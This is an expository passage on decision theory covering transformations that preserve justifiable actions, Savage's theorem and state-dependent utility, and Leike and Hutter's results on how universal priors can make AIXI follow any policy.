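Weinstein and Battigalli and colleagues showed that concave changes are enough to avoid losing actions. Curello and colleagues asked which changes guarantee this in every problem with finitely many actions and states, whatever the payoffs and whichever states the agent considers possible. They treat a change as a rule that converts an action's list of payoffs across the states into a new list, applied alike to all actions. Their theorem covers both kinds of dominance:

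| Guarantee | What the rule must do |
|---|---|
| No action becomes strictly dominated | Act state by state, with a weakly increasing, concave function in each state; or be constant in all states but at most one, and weakly increasing in that one |
| No action becomes weakly dominated | Act state by state, with a strictly increasing, concave function in each state; or be constant in every state |
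| No dominated action becomes undominated, for either kind of dominance | Act state by state, with a strictly increasing, convex function in each state |

A rule acts state by state if the new payoff in a state depends only on the old payoff in that state. The first two guarantees require this because two actions might pay the same in state 1 but different amounts in state 2. If only state 1 is possible, neither action dominates the other. But a rule that let the payoffs in state 2 affect those in state 1 could break the tie, making one action dominate. Insurance can also make one action dominate another. If an insurer replaces each action's payoffs with a fixed average, 60% of the payoff in state 1 plus 40% of the payoff in state 2, then A pays 1.8 in both states and B pays 1.2. No belief can now justify B, although it was best before for anyone sure of state 2.

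Concavity is necessary because some actions are only just undominated. When C pays (1.5, 1.5), it matches the coin toss between A and B. Cubing the payoffs gives C about 3.4 and the coin toss 13.5, so no belief can justify C any longer. For any increasing function that is not concave, one can build a similar table of three actions in which a justifiable action becomes unjustifiable.

If every action pays the same in state 1, the case is degenerate, because certainty of state 1 makes all actions tie and so justifies every one of them. An action justified this way can still be weakly dominated. For example, if we set all payoffs in state 1 to zero and leave those in state 2 unchanged, A pays (0, 0) and B pays (0, 3), so B weakly dominates A.

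The functions may differ between states. For example, doubling all payoffs in state 1 and leaving those in state 2 unchanged is both concave and convex, so it doesn't change which actions beliefs can justify. In the original table, A now becomes better than B when the probability of state 1 exceeds 1/3 instead of 1/2, though beliefs can still justify A and B but not C.

The theorem also implies that a fallback hidden from the observer, such as a relative who will help if things go badly, can't make a dominated action justifiable. Curello and colleagues show that access to an outside option, possibly of random value, has the same effect on behavior as lower risk aversion. Intuitively, a fallback makes gambling on A or B more attractive compared with playing safe with C.

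### Fixing only the ranking of outcomes

Economists often know how people rank outcomes but not how much risk they will accept. Ledyard (1986), in *The scope of the hypothesis of Bayesian equilibrium*, found that almost any behavior could then be an equilibrium of a game in which players have private information. In such an equilibrium, each player's strategy is best given that player's beliefs and the other players' strategies. For any undominated strategies, and any priors that rule nothing out, some increasing transformation of each player's utility function makes those strategies an equilibrium.

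A simplified case with one agent shows how much freedom this gives. Suppose we know that the agent is 90% sure of state 1 and prefers more money to less. With the original utilities, A is worth 2.7 and C is worth 1. If utility is instead the square root of the amount, A is still better, at 1.56 against 1. But if utility is the eleventh root of the amount, A is worth 0.995 and C is worth 1, so C is best even though the agent's belief is the same.

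Ledyard's result therefore doesn't address what beliefs can justify when values are fixed, because it holds beliefs fixed and lets the utility function vary. Guarino (2023), in *Revealing Sequential Rationality and Forward Induction*, lets both vary, counting a strategy as rational if some utility function that respects the known ranking makes it best under some beliefs. This approach doesn't explain behavior by a change of belief alone either.

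Some behavior still cannot be explained. Zambrano (2004), in *Testable implications of subjective expected utility theory*, notes that when observers know only how the agent ranks the outcomes of definite actions, a form of dominance still determines what they can rule out. No beliefs can justify an action that is worse than some other single action in every state, because increasing transformations of utility preserve the ranking within each state. Dominance by a mixture of actions is no longer enough to rule an action out, since the value of a mixture depends on the distances between utilities, which the ranking does not determine.

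According to Ledyard's *The scope of the hypothesis of Bayesian equilibrium*, assumptions about utilities, priors and equilibrium have meaningful implications only in combination. Ledyard did not conclude that the theory of equilibrium is empty. In the case of C, if the agent prefers larger sums and may hold any belief about the state, an observer can call the choice unjustifiable only if they know that the agent values a gain of $3,000 more than twice as much as a gain of $1,000.

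## Savage's theorem, state-dependent utility and what it means to hold values fixed

So far the observer has known the agent's utilities, or at least how the agent ranks the outcomes. Usually an observer has to infer both utilities and beliefs from the same behavior. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), the statistician Leonard Savage showed that a complete and consistent set of preferences seems to determine both. This result assumes that the agent values an outcome equally in every state. Without that assumption, a change of belief and a certain kind of change of values lead to exactly the same choices, so "holding values fixed" needs a more careful definition.

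### Savage's theorem

*On rereading Savage* (2021) traces the theorem to two earlier lines of work. Frank Ramsey (1931) and Bruno de Finetti (1937) derived probabilities from bets, in effect by taking the value of money as given. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern (1947) derived utilities from choices between gambles with known probabilities, and Savage then derived probabilities and utilities together.

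For Savage, an *act* is a function that assigns an outcome to every state. The agent must rank every act, including many that nobody could carry out. A *constant act* assigns the same outcome to every state. An *event* is a set of states, and it is *null* if the agent never cares which outcomes it would get in those states.

Savage's seven axioms are, roughly:

1. The agent can rank any two acts, and the ranking is transitive.
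2. If two acts have the same outcomes in some states, those states don't affect which act the agent prefers.
3. If the agent prefers x to y as a constant act, it also prefers getting x instead of y in any event that is not null, with everything else unchanged.
4. Which of two events the agent would rather bet on doesn't depend on the size of the prize.
5. The agent prefers at least one outcome to another.
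6. If the agent prefers one act to another, one can divide the states into events so small that changing an act's outcome in any one of them doesn't reverse the preference.
7. If an act is at least as good as every outcome that another act might have, it is at least as good as that other act.

If an agent's preferences satisfy these axioms, there is a utility function u and a belief p such that the agent always prefers the act with the higher expected utility. The utility function is unique except for its zero point and unit. The belief is unique, provided utility depends only on the outcome.

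Savage derives an agent's probabilities from its preferences between bets. If the agent would rather win a prize when E happens than when F happens, Savage infers that it considers E more likely than F. His sixth axiom lets us divide the states into many events of nearly equal likelihood and assign E a probability by comparing it with groups of these events. The axiom requires infinitely many states.

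Once u is fixed, the ranking of constant acts is fixed too, because an act that yields x in every state has expected utility u(x) under every belief. If an agent values $3,000 more than $1,000, no belief about the state can make it prefer a sure $1,000 to a sure $3,000. The probabilities can still vary, but they affect the choice between two acts only when one is better in some states and worse in others.

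### How many preference orderings beliefs can reach

Francis Anscombe and Robert Aumann (1963) devised a version with finitely many states, in which an act's outcome in each state is a lottery with known odds. It makes it easy to count how much freedom beliefs have. Take three states and four outcomes, and let f(x | s) be the probability that act f gives outcome x in state s. Suppose the agent ranks acts by a sum over the states:

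V(f) = Σₛ Σₓ f(x | s) · w(s, x)

The weight w(s, x) combines how likely the agent thinks state s is with how much it values x in that state. Adding a constant to all four weights in one state changes V by the same amount for every act, so it doesn't affect any choice. Neither does multiplying all 12 weights by the same positive number. Subtracting one constant for each of the three states and one scale factor leaves 12 − 3 − 1 = 8 free parameters.

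Expected utility adds the requirement that w(s, x) = p(s) · u(x). The four utilities have two free parameters once we choose a zero and a unit, and the three probabilities have two because they add up to 1.

| Kind of preferences | 3 states, 4 outcomes | n states, m outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Any sum over states | 8 | n(m − 1) − 1 |
| Expected utility, with u free | 4 | n + m − 3 |
| Expected utility, with u fixed | 2 | n − 1 |

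With u fixed, the four weights in each state are the same list of utilities multiplied by that state's probability. Beliefs can rescale the list, but they can't reorder it or change the relative gaps between outcomes. If we picked the 12 weights at random from a continuous distribution, the chance that some belief would fit them would be zero. With 10 states and 20 outcomes, beliefs determine 9 of the 189 parameters.

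Explaining a single choice is much easier. Some belief explains choosing f over g unless f is worse than g in every state. With random payoffs, as in the earlier count of dominated actions, the chance that such a belief exists is 7/8 for three states and 99.9% for ten.

The more choices a person makes, the harder it is to find one set of beliefs that explains them all. The possible beliefs about three states form a triangle, and each choice between two acts divides it with at most one straight line. Ten lines divide a plane into at most 56 regions, so, ignoring ties, beliefs can explain at most 56 of the 1,024 possible patterns of ten such choices.

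### How a change of belief resembles a change of values

The belief in Savage's theorem is unique only if the agent's utility for an outcome doesn't depend on the state. Let q be any other belief that gives positive probability to the same states as p. In each of those states,

p(s) · u(x) = q(s) · [p(s) / q(s)] · u(x)

The left side is an act's expected utility for an agent with belief p and utility function u, and the right side is its expected utility for an agent with belief q and the *state-dependent* utility function uₛ(x) = [p(s)/q(s)] · u(x). The two sides are equal for every act, so the agents always make the same choices.

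For example, take the person who thought the chance of rain was 30%, and compare someone who thinks it is 50%. The second person's utilities are 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 times the first person's in rain, and 0.7/0.5 = 1.4 times as large otherwise:

| Action | First person's utilities (rain, no rain) | Second person's utilities (rain, no rain) | Expected utility for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry a sound umbrella | 6, 8 | 3.6, 11.2 | 7.4 |
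| Wear a raincoat | 3, 9 | 1.8, 12.6 | 7.2 |
| Take nothing | 0, 10 | 0, 14 | 7 |
| Carry a broken umbrella | −1, 8 | −0.6, 11.2 | 5.3 |

The second person thinks rain is more likely but cares less about what happens if it rains. The same arithmetic applies to one person over time. If the first person's probability of rain rises to 50% while their values stay the same, they will act like someone whose probability is still 30% but who now cares 5/3 as much about differences between outcomes when it rains and 5/7 as much about those when it's dry.

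Karni (2007), in *Bayesian Decision Theory and the Representation of Beliefs*, proved that in Savage's setting we can't tell the two people apart by giving them new evidence. Suppose both hear a forecast of rain that is right nine times out of ten. Bayes' rule raises the first person's probability of rain to 79% and the second's to 90%. The sound umbrella is now worth 6.41 to the first person and 4.36 to the second, and taking nothing is worth 2.06 and 1.40. All the first person's expected utilities are 1.47 times the second's, so the two people still rank every action the same way.

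New evidence did separate the two investors in the startup example. They disagreed about how much money success would bring, but each valued a $1.2 billion offer the same whether the startup was going to succeed or fail. If the second investor had cared a ninth as much as the first about every dollar in the case of success, and nine times as much in the case of failure, the two would have kept agreeing.

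This ambiguity does not affect which actions some belief can justify. The theorem of Curello and colleagues implies that rescaling the utilities within a state leaves that set of actions unchanged. To determine the set, it is enough to know how the agent ranks the outcomes within each state and the relative sizes of the utility differences between them.

It does matter when we want to know which belief the agent has, or when we allow only some beliefs. Suppose we know that someone puts the chance of rain between 40% and 60%. The first person's utilities then justify taking only the sound umbrella, while the second person's also justify taking nothing if the probability is no more than about 44%. So to hold values fully fixed, we have to fix how much a gain in one state matters compared with a gain in another.

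### Aumann's letter and Savage's reply

In 1971 the game theorist Robert Aumann sent Savage a counterexample to the assumption that utility doesn't depend on the state. The economist Jacques Drèze later published their exchange, which begins with *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971* (1987). In Aumann's example, a man's wife needs an operation that will either cure her or kill her. If money would mean less to him after her death, he may prefer to bet on her survival even if he doesn't expect her to survive.

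Baccelli's *Do bets reveal beliefs?* (2015) develops the case. Mr. Smith is a surgeon who knows the procedure, so his wife wants to know what he thinks her chances of survival are, and a decision theorist offers him bets to find out. Baccelli considers four ways Smith might react to her death. In all of them, $x is worth x to him if she survives.

| If she dies, Smith would be | Value of $x to him then | His probability that she dies | What Savage's method infers from his bets |
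|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | √x | 1/2 | No consistent answer |
| Ascetic | −x | 1/3 | Less likely than an impossible event |
| Devastated | The same for every x | 1/2 | 0 |
| Downhearted | x/2 | 1/2 | 1/3 |

The cautious husband's preference between two bets can depend on the size of the prize. Suppose one bet pays if his wife dies and the other pays if some event occurs that has a 10% chance and can happen only if she survives. For a prize of $100, the bet on her death is worth 0.5 × √100 = 5 and the other is worth 0.1 × 100 = 10. For a prize of $9, they are worth 1.5 and 0.9. So he seems to think her death is less likely than the other event when the prize is large and more likely when it is small, which violates the fourth axiom.

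The ascetic husband would give up worldly things if his wife died, and having money would then make him worse off. He still prefers a guaranteed $1 to nothing, because the dollar has a 2/3 chance of making him better off by 1 and a 1/3 chance of making him worse off by 1. But he prefers a ticket that can never win to one that pays $1 if she dies, so his preferences violate the third axiom.

The other two husbands satisfy all of Savage's axioms, so the decision theorist couldn't tell from their bets that anything was wrong. To the downhearted husband, a bet of $1 on survival is worth 0.5 and a bet of $1 on death is worth 0.25. An observer who assumes that he values money equally whether his wife lives or dies will conclude that he gives survival a 2/3 chance. The devastated husband doesn't care what he wins if his wife dies, so her death is a null event and Savage's theorem gives it a probability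 of zero. If Mrs. Smith relied on this result, she would agree to the operation thinking that her husband was sure it would succeed.

Baccelli calls an event *cognitively null* if the agent is certain it won't happen, and *conatively null* if nothing would matter to the agent if it did. Choices between Savage's acts can't distinguish the two cases. Baccelli argues that even when all the axioms hold, the only safe conclusion about beliefs is that a non-null event has a positive probability.

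Savage replied that Aumann had described the outcomes wrongly. Smith's outcomes are combinations such as "$50 and the operation has failed", rather than sums of money such as $50. If an outcome includes everything that Smith cares about, its value no longer varies with the state.

But Savage's axioms require the agent to rank every function from states to outcomes, and most of these functions now make no sense. Three sums of money and two states give six of the new outcomes and therefore 36 acts, of which only nine are possible. Each of the other 27 assigns some state an outcome that contradicts it, such as "$50 and the operation has succeeded" in the state where it fails. *A Note on States and Acts in Theories of Decision under Uncertainty* discusses three ways of dealing with these incoherent acts and finds that each limits what choice experiments can reveal about beliefs. Baccelli also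 objects that Savage's proposal leaves no way to express state-dependent utility, although insurance economists routinely assume that the value of money depends on a person's health.

Savage's redescription is a good way to define fixed values, because a utility function over full outcomes specifies how much $50 matters in each case. But it does not show how an observer could discover that function. In the nine possible acts, each full outcome occurs in only one state, so rescaling the utilities in that state can always compensate for a different probability.

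The probabilities Savage's method yields can even depend on how the prizes are described. Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, adapts an example from Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane (1990) in which prizes come in two currencies, dollars and crowns. A crown is worth $1 if event E happens and $2 if it doesn't. An agent is indifferent between a bet that pays a dollar if E happens and one that pays a dollar if it doesn't. If we assume that a dollar is worth the same to the agent in both cases, the probability of E is 1/2. But the agent would pay twice as much for a bet that pays a crown if E doesn't happen as for one that pays a crown if it does. If we assume that a crown is worth the same to the agent in both cases, the probability of E is 1/3. The agent's preferences are the same in both calculations and satisfy the axioms in either currency.

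Ramsey started from an "ethically neutral" event, one that the agent doesn't care about for its own sake. If the agent is also indifferent between betting for and against it, the agent's probability for it is 1/2. Baccelli replies that bets can't establish that an event is neutral in the required sense, so Ramsey's method again assumes what the observer needs to find out.

### Whether choices can show which one changed

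Edi Karni argues that state-independent utility is a convention. Savage's axioms don't imply it, and no choice between Savage's acts could refute it. So even if an agent has definite beliefs and satisfies every axiom, nobody can test whether the probabilities in Savage's theorem are the agent's own. The difference can matter in practice. In *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making*, Karni (2008) notes that an insurer who represents a client's present preferences correctly but with the wrong probabilities may mispredict how the client will respond to news. The insurer may then offer a new policy that the client accepts but that gives the client the wrong incentives.

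Some decision theorists propose to stop separating beliefs from values. The weights w(s, x) are enough to predict most behavior that interests economists, even if nobody knows which part of a weight is probability. This doesn't help Mrs. Smith, who wants her husband's expert opinion, not a prediction of his bets. In Karni and Schmeidler's *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities*, the probabilities are also not unique, but the paper gives an economic reason for selecting one distribution.

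In another approach, which Baccelli discusses at length, Karni and David Schmeidler ask the agent to rank imaginary lotteries in which the chance of each state is given. Suppose Smith is told to imagine that the operation has a 50% chance of success. If failure would leave him downhearted, he will consider $10 after success as good as $20 after failure, so money is worth half as much to him after failure. Suppose he also treats $10 on success as equal to $20 on failure in his real bets. The difference in the value of money fully explains this, so he must actually consider success and failure equally likely. If he had instead valued $10 equally after success and after failure in the imaginary lottery, we would infer from his real bets that he gives success a 2/3 chance.

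Baccelli points out that Smith must compare lotteries with different chances of success as well as those with the same chance. He must even compare "$100 and the operation has succeeded" with "$0 and the operation has failed". Nobody could offer him that choice, because it would let him choose whether his wife lives. Baccelli concludes that to identify the beliefs of someone with no influence over the events, we need preferences that go beyond choices. Even these preferences don't fully reveal the devastated husband's beliefs, though they show that her death is conatively null for him.

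Drèze and Karni instead study agents who can influence events. Karni's agents choose actions, such as a diet, together with bets, such as a health insurance policy, and may receive information first. An example shows how this helps. An agent will turn out either healthy or ill. One observer thinks the agent believes it has an 80% chance of being healthy if it diets and a 50% chance if it doesn't. This observer also thinks that a certain insurance policy would give the agent a utility of 10 whether it is healthy or ill. With this policy, the agent is indifferent between dieting and not dieting, as this observer predicts.

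A second observer halves the agent's utilities in illness and doubles the weight on illness to compensate. The chances of health are then 67% with the diet and 33% without, and the policy is worth 8.33 with the diet and 6.67 without. To explain the agent's indifference, this observer has to add that dieting multiplies the agent's utility by 1.2 and not dieting multiplies it by 1.5, which brings both values to 10.

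Then the agent gets a test result that is four times as likely for people who will be ill as for people who will be healthy. According to the first observer, the policy is still worth 10 either way, so the agent should remain indifferent. According to the second observer, it is now worth 8 with the diet and 8.33 without, so the agent should stop dieting. The agent's next choice can therefore show that one of the observers is wrong. The calculation assumes that the test changes only the agent's beliefs, as Karni's theory does. Karni also needs enough variety in the possible observations to rule out every alternative to the true prior.

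Smith can't influence the operation, so this method would not reveal his beliefs. Drèze and Rustichini (2000), in *State-dependent utility and decision theory*, likewise conclude that choices don't identify probabilities when the agent is only betting against nature. Influence also creates a difficulty. In an example of Drèze's, an archer offered $100 for missing a target may accept because he can miss on purpose. *States and Eventualities* points out more generally that Savage's approach implicitly assumes the states to be independent of the process we use to observe preferences.

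By 2019, according to Baccelli, the prevailing view was that every model of belief has this problem and that only the agent's influence over events can solve it. The decision theorist Robert Nau had concluded that we should treat probabilities as basic and learn them from what people tell us. Baccelli's paper disputes the prevailing view by looking at agents who don't maximize expected utility.

Return to the person who gives rain a 30% chance. Another belief multiplies the probability of rain by some factor a and the probability of dry weather by some factor b. The new probabilities must add up to 1:

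0.3a + 0.7b = 1

This equation has infinitely many solutions, including a = 5/3 and b = 5/7, which gave the 50% belief in the table. Now take a maxmin agent, who considers every chance of rain between 30% and 60% and judges each act by its lowest expected utility. For acts that do better in rain, this agent uses 30%. For acts that do worse in rain it uses 60%, so the same factors must also satisfy

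0.6a + 0.4b = 1

The only solution to both equations is a = b = 1, so rescaling the utilities can't make different beliefs fit this agent's choices. Baccelli proves that the same holds in general if the agent's choices involve as many linearly independent probability distributions as there are states. The proof assumes that the rescaling factors are the same for every act.

Oddly, we can identify the beliefs of some agents who depart from expected utility but not of those who follow it. Baccelli does not think this rescues the attempt to infer beliefs from choices. The problem remains for expected utility, which is the standard theory of rational choice. And a maxmin agent's range of 30% to 60% may reflect a dislike of uncertainty as well as the agent's beliefs.

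Philosophers have had a similar dispute about everyday explanations of action. Mongin (2011) rejects the view, associated with Donald Davidson, that decision theory can separate desire from belief no better than ordinary psychology can, and argues that decision theory overcomes some of ordinary psychology's limitations. The results above support a modest version of this claim. If we assume only expected utility and observe only bets on events outside the agent's control, we can't separate beliefs from values, but we can if we add assumptions about the agent's utilities or observe an agent who influences events and learns.

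### Whether a change of belief can replace a change of values

A change of belief that keeps the same states possible always has an equivalent change of values, as long as utilities may vary with the state. The reverse is not true. Suppose there are two actions, and let M(s, o) be how much choosing the first instead of the second raises the probability of outcome o in state s. The advantage of the first action in that state is

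D(s) = Σₒ M(s, o) · u(o)

If L(e | s) is the probability of seeing evidence e in state s, the agent prefers the first action after seeing e when

Σₛ L(e | s) · p(s) · D(s) > 0

So the products p(s) · D(s) determine how the agent responds to any evidence. Suppose a change of values turns D(s) into D′(s). The agent would behave the same way if it kept its old values and its belief changed from p to q, with q(s) proportional to p(s) · D′(s)/D(s). These numbers can be probabilities only if none of them is negative.

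For the original umbrella carrier, the sound umbrella's advantage over taking nothing is 6 in rain and −2 in dry weather. Suppose the person comes to hate getting wet, and the advantage in rain doubles to 12. Doubling the odds of rain while keeping the old utilities would lead to the same choices between the umbrella and nothing, whatever forecast the person hears. If they originally thought the chance of rain was 30%, the odds were 3 to 7, and doubling them to 6 to 7 gives a probability of 46%.

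Suppose the person comes to love walking in the rain without an umbrella, so that the advantage in rain changes from 6 to −6. The formula would then give rain a negative probability. With the new values, the person never takes the umbrella, however strong the evidence of rain. With the old values, someone who gives rain even a 1% chance will take the umbrella after a forecast that is more than 33 times as likely before rain as before dry weather. Only someone who gives rain zero probability would never take the umbrella with the old values. A change of belief therefore can't fully imitate a change of values that reverses which action is better in a state the agent still gives positive probability.

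A single choice, or weak evidence, may not reveal the difference. If the only available forecast is right nine times out of ten, anyone who initially puts the chance of rain below about 3.6% will leave the umbrella at home whatever the forecast, even with the old values.

If an outcome's utility can't vary with the state, some changes of belief have no equivalent change of values either. To imitate a change of belief exactly, the new utilities must give the right D′(s) in every state, which means satisfying one equation per state. With m outcomes there are only m − 1 useful unknowns, since adding a constant to every utility makes no difference. Imitating every such change therefore requires at least one more outcome than there are states.

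An agent that cares only about winning or losing must bet on one of two horses. Changing the value of a win can make the agent more or less eager to win, or make it want to lose, but can't change how it weighs evidence for one horse against evidence for the other. So if an agent that wants to win starts to require less evidence before backing the first horse, its beliefs must have changed. But this inference depends on Savage's convention. If the agent might have started to enjoy winning more when the first horse wins, the observer again can't tell whether its beliefs or its values changed.

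A change of belief multiplies all the differences in utility between actions in a given state by the same number. When there are more than two actions, it therefore can't imitate most changes in attitude to risk. After the concave transformation in the previous section, the umbrella carrier chooses the raincoat when they believe the chance of rain is around 17%. With the original utilities, the raincoat at best ties with another option, so no change of belief can reproduce how the more risk-averse person responds to different forecasts.

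## Beliefs about what actions do, and priors that can enforce any policy

The agents discussed so far mostly know what each action would lead to in each state. Their beliefs can also cover the effects of actions if a state is defined as a full list of what each action would lead to.

Suppose someone can pull a red, a green or a blue lever, and each lever delivers either a prize worth 1 or nothing. There are 2³ = 8 states, from "no lever works" to "all three work". A person who is certain that only the blue lever works expects 1 from blue and 0 from the others, so blue is the only best choice. The person doesn't need to be certain. If they think the levers work independently, with a 51% chance for blue and 50% for each of the others, blue is still the only best choice, and all eight states remain possible. A similar belief would justify red or green. No lever is worse in every state than another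 lever or a mixture of levers, so the Wald-Pearce lemma doesn't rule out any of them.

If beliefs may pair any action with any outcome, some belief justifies an action if and only if the action's best possible result is worth at least as much as the worst possible result of every alternative. The belief most favorable to an action is that it will turn out as well as possible and every alternative as badly as possible. If even that belief doesn't justify the action, some alternative is better in every state. When utility depends only on the outcome and at least two outcomes differ in utility, every action meets this condition, and some belief makes it uniquely best.

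### Choices from several menus

Several choices together can still rule out every fixed belief. Suppose we offer the person each pair of levers in turn and then all three levers at once, which allows 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 24 patterns of choice. A person with one fixed belief and no ties always picks the available lever they think is most likely to give a prize, so their choices follow a single ranking. Only six of the 24 patterns do, and a suitable belief can produce any of these six. No fixed belief explains strictly preferring red to green, green to blue and blue to red. With four levers and every menu of two or more, 24 of the 20,736 patterns follow a single ranking.

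This restriction disappears if ties count, because a person who thinks every lever is equally likely to work can choose in any pattern. It also disappears if a lever's effect can depend on which other levers are on offer. Someone might think, for example, that the blue lever works only when the red one is also on offer. Beliefs of this kind can make any pattern of choices uniquely best.

An agent that acts repeatedly can believe that the effect of an action depends on everything that has happened before. The results it observes may contradict its beliefs, but Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that experience often can't rule out the stranger priors.

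### AIXI and universal priors

Their proof concerns AIXI, a theoretical agent that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000 as a model of ideal general intelligence. At each step AIXI takes an action and receives a *percept*, made up of an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. The utility of a whole history is a weighted average of its rewards, in which later rewards typically count for less. The proof keeps this utility function fixed and varies only the prior.

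The prior is about environments. An *environment* is a rule that gives the probability of each percept after any history and any action, so it specifies what every course of action would lead to. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program can simulate (strictly, every one whose probabilities a program can approximate from below). It combines them in a *universal mixture*:

ξ(percepts | actions) = Σ w(ν) · ν(percepts | actions)

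The sum runs over all these environments ν. The weights w(ν) must all be positive and add up to at most 1. The usual choice is w(ν) = 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program for ν, so each extra bit halves the weight.

AIXI is the policy with the highest expected utility under the prior ξ. Other agents may still get more reward in some environments, as *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains. No computer can run AIXI exactly, but theorists use it to study what ideal agents would do.

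The length of the shortest program depends on the choice of *universal Turing machine*, an abstract computer that can run any program. This choice matters little for pure prediction in the long run, because switching machines changes the number of errors a universal prior makes on a computable sequence of bits by at most a constant. Young (2026), in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, points out that such error bounds are finite but can be arbitrarily large. Leike and Hutter showed that AIXI has no comparable guarantee. Unlike a predictor, which sees the next bit whatever it guessed, an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes.

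### How a threat can enforce a policy

Leike and Hutter use *hell* to mean a situation in which the agent receives a reward of 0 forever. Their *dogmatic prior* makes AIXI follow a chosen policy by leading it to expect that deviating would land it in hell.

Take any computable policy π, any universal mixture ξ and any small positive number ε. The theorem is that there is another universal mixture ξ′ under which the action π prescribes is the only optimal one whenever the agent has followed π so far and the expected utility of continuing to follow it, according to ξ, is greater than ε.

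The proof works as follows, with ε = 0.01:

1. Construct an environment ν that produces percepts with the same probabilities as ξ for as long as the agent follows π. From the first deviation on, ν pays 0 forever. Because π is computable, ν is one of the environments that AIXI already considers.
2. Define the new prior as ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ. This gives ν a weight of 0.5 and ξ a weight of 0.005, so the odds are 100 to 1 in favor of ν. Every environment in ξ still has a positive weight, so ξ′ is also a universal mixture.
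3. Suppose the agent follows π for a while. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by the ratio of the probabilities that ν and ξ gave to what the agent saw. These probabilities are equal, so the odds stay at 100 to 1 however long the agent obeys. As shares of the total, the weights are 0.9901 for ν and 0.0099 for ξ.
4. If the agent keeps following π, ν and ξ predict the same rewards. The expected utility is therefore V(h), which is more than 0.01 by assumption.
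5. If the agent deviates, it gets 0 in ν and at most 1 in ξ. The expected utility is at most 0.9901 × 0 + 0.0099 × 1 = 0.0099, which is less than 0.01.

For any ε, the inequality is

value of deviating ≤ ε/(1 + ε) < ε < value of obeying

Suppose an agent has two levers and a dogmatic prior that enforces "always pull left". The left lever gives a reward of 0.02 every time, and the right lever would give 1. Once the agent has learned the left lever's reward, it expects 0.02 from continuing to pull left and at most 0.0099 from trying the right lever. It therefore never tries the right lever, and loses 98% of the reward it could have had. Its beliefs about the left lever are correct, and a single pull of the right lever would refute ν, which assigned zero probability to a reward of 1 after a deviation.

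ν must imitate ξ while the agent obeys. *versions of aixi can be arbitrarily stupid*, a forum discussion of the theorem, started with an example in which the agent expects a small fixed reward for outputting 0. A commenter objected that AIXI would quickly notice the reward was missing, and suggested instead an agent that keeps outputting "I am stupid" because its prior predicts ordinary rewards for this sentence and hell for anything else. Stopping this agent would require withholding reward until its expectations fell below ε. If ε is tiny, this may be impossible in practice, because a stray cosmic ray could occasionally trigger a reward.

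*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike 2016) gives a version of the proof that doesn't need ν to imitate the whole mixture. It pairs each environment with a twin that behaves identically while the agent follows π but sends the agent to hell if it deviates. The twin gets a share 1 − ε of the environment's original weight, and the environment keeps the remaining ε. The argument therefore also works for smaller classes of environments, provided they contain the twins.

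### Imitated policies and short lifetimes

The theorem implies that AIXI can imitate any computable policy as closely as we like. For any tolerance, some universal prior keeps AIXI's expected utility from the start within that tolerance of the policy's in every environment, including uncomputable ones. This is possible because distant rewards hardly matter. If each step counts 99% as much as the one before, all the steps after step 459 together carry less than 1% of the total weight. There are finitely many possible histories up to that step, and V(h) is positive for all of them, so we can choose an ε below the smallest V(h). AIXI then copies the policy for 459 steps, and whatever it does afterwards changes its expected utility by less than 0.01.

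If the agent has a finite lifetime, and so cares only about the first m steps, then for any deterministic policy, even one that no program can compute in full, some universal prior makes that policy's actions the only optimal ones throughout those steps. With two actions, two possible percepts and a lifetime of three steps, a policy specifies 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 choices. There are 2⁷ = 128 such policies, and each is uniquely optimal under some universal prior. By contrast, when the agent knew its payoffs and the reliability of ten possible observations, priors could justify only 11 of the 1,024 rules. If the agent may also be wrong about what its actions do after each observation, suitable priors can justify all 1,024.

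Leike and Hutter also describe an *indifference prior*, a single prior under which every policy is optimal for a given finite lifetime. Suppose there are two actions, 0 and 1. Under this prior, a random key with one bit per step scrambles the agent's actions before they reach the environment, which receives the opposite action wherever the key has a 1. All keys are equally likely, so at each step the environment is equally likely to receive 0 or 1 whatever the agent does. Learning earlier bits of the key doesn't help the agent predict later ones. The agent's actions therefore don't affect its expected reward, and all policies tie. A constant utility function would also make all policies tie, but here the agent still prefers high rewards to low ones and believes that it can't influence them.

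These results undermine a proposed measure of intelligence. Shane Legg and Hutter (2007) define a policy's intelligence as its expected reward over all computable environments, weighted by a universal prior. Every computable policy, including "do nothing", gets almost the highest possible score under some universal prior. Even if the measure's prior is fixed, AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the minimum when given a suitable dogmatic prior of its own.

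### Why no policy is dominated

Leike and Hutter also proved that if every computable environment is possible, no policy even weakly dominates another. In their terms, every policy is *Pareto optimal*.

The proof starts with any policy and a challenger that does better in some environment. After some history, the two policies must choose different actions for the first time. Another environment replays the percepts of this history, then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent takes the original policy's action and 0 forever if it doesn't. The original policy does better than the challenger here, so the challenger doesn't dominate it. A program for this environment only has to store one history and one action, so the environment is computable even if the policy isn't.

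Leike extended the theorem to policies that choose at random, so mixtures can't dominate a policy either. The proof uses only very simple environments with finitely many states, so the theorem holds for classes much smaller than the class of all computable environments.

Carrying the broken umbrella was impossible to justify only because the agent knew that umbrellas don't affect the weather. An agent that considers every computable environment possible always gives some probability to one that rewards carrying it.

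### Where the threat fails

Even if a policy is undominated, a dogmatic prior may not hold an agent to it forever. The prior guarantees obedience only until the agent expects less than ε from obeying. AIXI learns the value of the policy it is following, so if obeying actually yields no reward, its expectation eventually falls below any fixed ε. It then has little to lose by deviating and may try something else. Choosing a smaller ε in advance can extend the guarantee, but not indefinitely.

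This limit partly depends on requiring the prior to be universal. Suppose an agent is certain that each further step of obedience has a 50% chance of starting a permanent reward of 1, and that any deviation leads to hell. After a million steps without reward, it still expects the next step to have a 50% chance of starting the reward, and obeying is still uniquely best. Its belief doesn't change because it gives zero probability to an environment in which obedience is never rewarded. A universal prior gives that environment a positive weight, which grows as more steps pass without reward.

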